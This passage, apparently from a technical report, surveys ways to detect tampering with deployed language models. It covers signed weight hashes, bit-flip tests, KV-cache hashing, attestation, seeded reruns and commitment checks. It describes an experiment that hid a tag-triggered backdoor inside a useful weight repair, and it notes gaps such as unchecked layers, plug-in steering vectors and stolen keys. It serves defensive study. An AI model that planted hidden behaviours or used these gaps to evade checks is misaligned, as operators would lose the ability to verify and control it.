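In the same month, *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) showed how difficult that decision can be. GPT-6 Astra had earlier repaired a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by rewriting about 130,000 of its weights (0.016%). The repair raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

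Mendoza-Smith looked for new values for exactly the same weights, to keep the improvement and add a harmless second behaviour. The model was meant to begin its output with a certain phrase whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. On one set of 283 prompts, the phrase appeared 94.7% of the time with the tag and never without it.

When Mendoza-Smith ran both models on the mathematics test, the one with the second behaviour scored 50.5% and the honest repair scored 51.5%. Someone who had ordered the repair and checked only the test score and the number of changed weights would have had no reason for suspicion. Three more attempts with the same procedure gave similar results. On another set of prompts, a similar tag triggered the hidden behaviour 6% of the time, but an auditor would have to guess something close to the real tag to discover this.

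The experiment shows that a small, useful change to a model can also contain a hidden behaviour. It doesn't show that an AI would add one on its own initiative, because Mendoza-Smith found the new values by mathematical optimisation. Comparing the repaired model with a clean copy of the original wouldn't easily expose the behaviour, because both repairs change the same weights and the owner expects those weights to differ. If the owner then accepted the repair and took a new fingerprint of the model, the hidden behaviour would become part of the reference.

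## Integrity checks made from outside the model

In the human body, the copy of a motor command is safe from interference because nobody else can reach it. Security engineers protect a machine's reference similarly, by storing it where an intruder can't write, such as on another computer or in a protected part of a chip. Checks that use this reference don't depend on what a model reports about itself.

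### Hashes and signatures of the weights

An owner who stored a cryptographic hash of the weights while they were good can detect any later change to the file. A company that downloads a model also needs to know that the hash it compares with is genuine. The model's producer can sign the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for this, in which one signature covers a list of hashes for all of a model's files, including the settings and the tokenizer.

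A signature protects the files only between signing and checking. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) warns that an insider could alter a model after training but before publication. It recommends signing as early as possible and checking again just before loading the weights into memory. The check is also reliable only if nobody has stolen the signer's identity, which Sigstore's *Security model* says its signing service can't guarantee. According to Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, the signing tools leave it to users to make sure the check is run when they deploy a model.

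A valid signature doesn't mean that the contents are safe. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, describes malware that people trusted because it had a signature. If a model already has a backdoor when its producer signs it, the signature is still valid. A legitimate update fails the check until someone signs the new version, because the hash shows only that the file has changed, not whether the change was harmful.

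### Flipped bits in memory

A running model uses a copy of the weights in memory, and that copy can change while the file stays intact. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which flipping 5 to 25 bits disabled a model's safeguards.

While the weights are intact, their defence feeds a fixed sequence of tokens into the model and stores the last layer's output, which takes up less than a kilobyte. It repeats the test after each user's request, before releasing the reply, and raises an alarm if the output differs at all from the stored one.

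The researchers flipped single bits at random, 500,000 times in each of ten models. They report detecting up to 99% of these flips and adding about 1–7.7% to the running time, but for most models they didn't achieve both at once. A 200-token test added that 1–7.7% and detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of the flips. A 1,000-token test added between 3.5% and 28.9%, and detection passed 99% in only two of the ten models. The missed flips were mostly in the least significant bits of a weight, and they made no meaningful difference to how well the model predicted text.

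Tahmasivand and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's design and all its weights, and they treat accidental faults the same way as attacks. They also tried two published attacks on one model and detected every attempt. But neither random flips nor those attacks show how well the method would work against someone who knew the test. Such an attacker might change only the stored vectors for words that the test doesn't contain. An operator could make this harder by keeping the test secret and changing it occasionally.

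A clean copy also helps with repairs. *BitFlipScope* (2025) reports tracing a fault to the exact bit by comparing a damaged model with a clean one. Without a clean copy, the method used the damaged model as its own reference and could only narrow the fault down to a block of layers.

### Hashes of cached activations

Neither of these checks protects the key-value cache, which changes with every conversation. In April 2026, *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* proposed hashing the blocks that many requests share. The paper assumes the attacker is another customer on the same GPU, with no special privileges, who uses Rowhammer to flip a bit in a shared block. Nobody has yet shown that an attacker can physically hit a chosen block, so the paper simulates the flips in software.

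Most flips were hard to notice. Each number in the cache had 16 bits, and flipping any one of 13 of those bits almost always left the reply fluent. In one case, a list of example atoms changed from "Hydrogen" or "Helium" to "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen".

Their defence hashes each shared block once the model has computed it, stores the hash separately from the GPU's cache, and compares it with a fresh hash whenever a request reuses the block. If the two differ, the software discards the block and recomputes it. This caught all 120 flips in the test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests. It didn't measurably slow the server down, but the researchers sent one request at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. They expect a larger slowdown on ordinary servers.

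The check misses a bit that flips after it runs but before the GPU reads the block. The hash also records whatever the block contained when the model finished it, which is a larger gap for detecting tampering in general. If someone had been adding a bread vector at that point, the stored hash would match the altered block. The maintainers of vLLM, the serving software, declined the patch because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

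### Trusted hardware

A customer can't see which files a provider has loaded or what else is running on the server. Remote attestation is meant to solve this. *πCreds* (2026) explains that the processor signs a measurement of the code it has loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built into it. The customer compares this measurement with the expected one. The hardware also encrypts the running software's memory and detects attempts to alter it, so even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to write to the weights, activations or cache.

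This protection can now run with little slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that it reduced the rate at which models produced text by about 1–3% on a well-configured system, but by 30–40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid measured only the slowdown and assumed that the protection was secure.

The security of these checks depends on the manufacturer's keys. *πCreds* cites an attack in which people with physical access to a machine extracted the signing key by tapping its memory. Anyone with the key can sign a false measurement, which corrupts the reference for every later check. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that these processors aren't designed to resist physical attack, so customers have to assess separately where the machine is and who has physical access to it.

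Attestation can also miss tampering that uses the approved software as intended. If an operator loads a malicious steering vector through a feature of that software, the code still matches its measurement unless the measurement also covers plug-ins. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a design that requires trusting much less of the machine. A trusted processor sends the attention calculations to an untrusted GPU and checks the results before using them.

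### Why an honest rerun may not match

Rerunning a reply on a clean copy of the model is hard to interpret as a test for tampering, because two computers often give different results. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

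A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it is processing together. The order slightly changes the result, and when two tokens have nearly equal scores, that can change which one is chosen. The rest of the reply then continues from different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different replies. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that an auditor who finds a mismatch therefore can't conclude that the provider cheated.

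Auditors can allow for rounding by setting a tolerance. *TAO* (2025) sets separate error limits for each operation in the network. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the recorded data, and it confirms that the computation was correct by checking for a numerical match within a tolerance. Any tolerance leaves an intruder some room to make small changes undetected.

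Karvonen and colleagues narrow that room by having both sides use the same random numbers. To draw a token, most serving software adds random noise to each token's logit and picks the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit, gᵢ is the noise and T is the temperature, which sets how much the noise counts. A checker who knows the seed that generated the noise can work out the same totals and measure

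δ = z(checker's choice) − z(token in the text)

Suppose the checker's highest total is 12.40, for "soup". If the reply has "stew", with a total of 12.39, δ is 0.01 and rounding could explain it. If the reply has "bread", with a total of 7.40, δ is 5 and rounding is a very unlikely explanation.

A checker who has the seed can repeat the random draw, so δ corresponds to the comparator's error signal without the noise of that draw. In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly that a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. The researchers judged tokens in batches, so an operator looking for one inserted word would also need to check the largest individual errors.

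Comparing activations alone wouldn't reveal an inserted word. Karvonen and colleagues note that a provider could write any text, run the model over it and report activations that match perfectly. A prefill would also pass this comparison.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that an auditor with good enough records can usually treat any mismatch as a failure, without allowing a tolerance. In Cankaya's tests, repeated runs matched bit for bit when the GPU type, the software, the division of work between GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests processed together) were all the same. The only exceptions were some routines for compressed weights, which add numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of these conditions stay fixed while a server runs, so the operator would only have to record the batch size at each step. Cankaya also wrote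 a program that exactly reproduces the results of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor.

### Checking a computation without repeating it

A full rerun needs hardware that can run the whole model. Baser and colleagues designed TensorCommitments for customers who have the weights but no GPU, and they assume that the provider may alter the weights, activations or prompt, or run a cheaper model, but can't break the cryptography.

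The provider commits to its activations by publishing a short value that it can't later match to different activations. The customer chooses which layers to check only after this commitment. The provider then reveals the requested activations, with proofs that they belong to the commitment, and the customer recomputes a few of them from the weights. On a 13-billion-weight LLaMA2 model, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time and took the customer 12 milliseconds. Baser and colleagues report that the method detected 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for the best earlier method of its kind, which needs a large GPU to check the result.

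The check misses errors in layers that the customer doesn't select and errors small enough to pass as rounding. It also relies on someone having set up the cryptography honestly. The way the customer selects layers matters when the provider knows the method. If the customer always checked the most influential layers, the provider could escape detection every time by tampering with other layers, but only 4% of such attacks changed the output. With random selection, about 20% of attacks escaped detection, but 10.6% both escaped detection and changed the output.

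Customers of closed models don't have the weights. A zero-knowledge proof can convince them that the provider ran the right computation without revealing the weights, but it is very slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a reply of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the computation. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took about 450 seconds on a GPU. In tests on five models, the system didn't wrongly reject any of 1.85 million blocks of calculations. But it is meant to catch providers who save money by running something cheaper. By default, it accepts a reply even if just under half the computation or just under half the tokens are wrong. Song explicitly excludes small changes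 to the output, so the system would not catch an intruder who replaced one word.

### Outside checks compared with self-report

| Check | Altered activations | Altered weights | Inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Claude Opus 4.1 detected about 20% at the best settings | The altered weights also produce the answer | Depends on the model, the question and how odd the text is |
| Signed hash of the files | Not covered | Detects any change to the files since signing | Not covered |
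| Fixed test input | Detects a change only if it is also present during the test | Detected 91–99.8% of single flipped bits with a 200-token test | Not covered |
| Hash of cached blocks | Detects changes to a stored block after hashing | Not covered | Not covered |
| Trusted hardware | Blocks or detects outside writes to protected memory | The same, plus changed files if the measurement covers them | Accepts anything sent as a normal request |
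| Rerun on a clean copy with the same seed | Detects changes that affect which tokens the model draws | The same | Detects words that the model wouldn't have drawn |
| Sampled check of committed activations | Detects large enough errors in the layers checked | The same | Detects some changes to the prompt |

Self-report is the only check in the table that needs no reference outside the model, and it covers all three kinds of tampering to some extent. Each outside check covers less but is much more reliable for what it does cover, so an operator would need several of them.

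A simpler way to detect inserted text would be for the serving software to store every token it samples and compare this record with the turns labelled as the model's own. A cache swap like the one that made Llama accept a prefilled reply as its own would leave the record correct, as long as the intruder couldn't also write to it.

### What a false-alarm rate means at scale

Although Lindsey saw no false alarms in 100 clean trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be 3%, because at that rate 100 trials would produce none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The true rate could also be far lower, but an operator has to plan for the possibility that it is 3%.

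Suppose the operator checks a million conversations, of which an intruder has altered 10. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the clean conversations produce about 30,000 alarms. If the model detects 20% of the altered ones, it raises 2 true alarms, or about one in every 15,000 alarms. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 2,500 hours, and the operator would still miss the other 8 altered conversations.

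For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 2 in a million. To establish this by testing alone, researchers would need around 1.5 million clean trials without a false alarm. The test of cache hashing used only 3,000 clean requests, which is compatible with a rate of up to 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million. But the actual rate for a hash should be much lower, because unchanged bits always produce the same hash. There is no comparable argument for a model's answers to a question about its own state.

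A weak alarm could still help the operator decide which conversations to rerun. Rerunning the roughly 3% of the million that set off the model's alarm would find 2 of the 10 altered ones, while rerunning a random 3% would take about the same amount of computing and find 0.3 on average.

### When repeating a check helps

Asking the model more than once could in principle make it a good alarm. Suppose the operator asks 50 questions about each conversation and investigates only if the model reports tampering at least 10 times. If each answer is independent of the others, with the same 3% false alarm rate and 20% detection rate, this produces about 2 false alarms in a million conversations and catches between 5 and 6 of the 10 altered ones.

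But the answers probably aren't independent, since some text, like the obsessive lines about sushi, makes false alarms much more likely. In the worst case, asking 50 questions is no better than asking one. If 3% of conversations contain something that makes a model say "yes" every time it is asked, 50 questions still produce 30,000 false alarms. Missed alarms can repeat too. Gemma never detected injections of "monuments", so asking it again wouldn't help.

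Outside checks face the same problem, but engineers can do more about it. *AttestLLM* (2025) repeatedly checks a few layers of a model running on a customer's own device. If an intruder has altered one layer of 40 and each round checks 4 at random, the chance of missing the change is 90% in one round but about 0.5% after 50 rounds (0.9⁵⁰). This calculation assumes that the intruder leaves the change in place and cannot predict which layers will be checked next. To keep the selection unpredictable, the system makes it inside trusted hardware. If the intruder gains control of that hardware, all 50 rounds can fail together.
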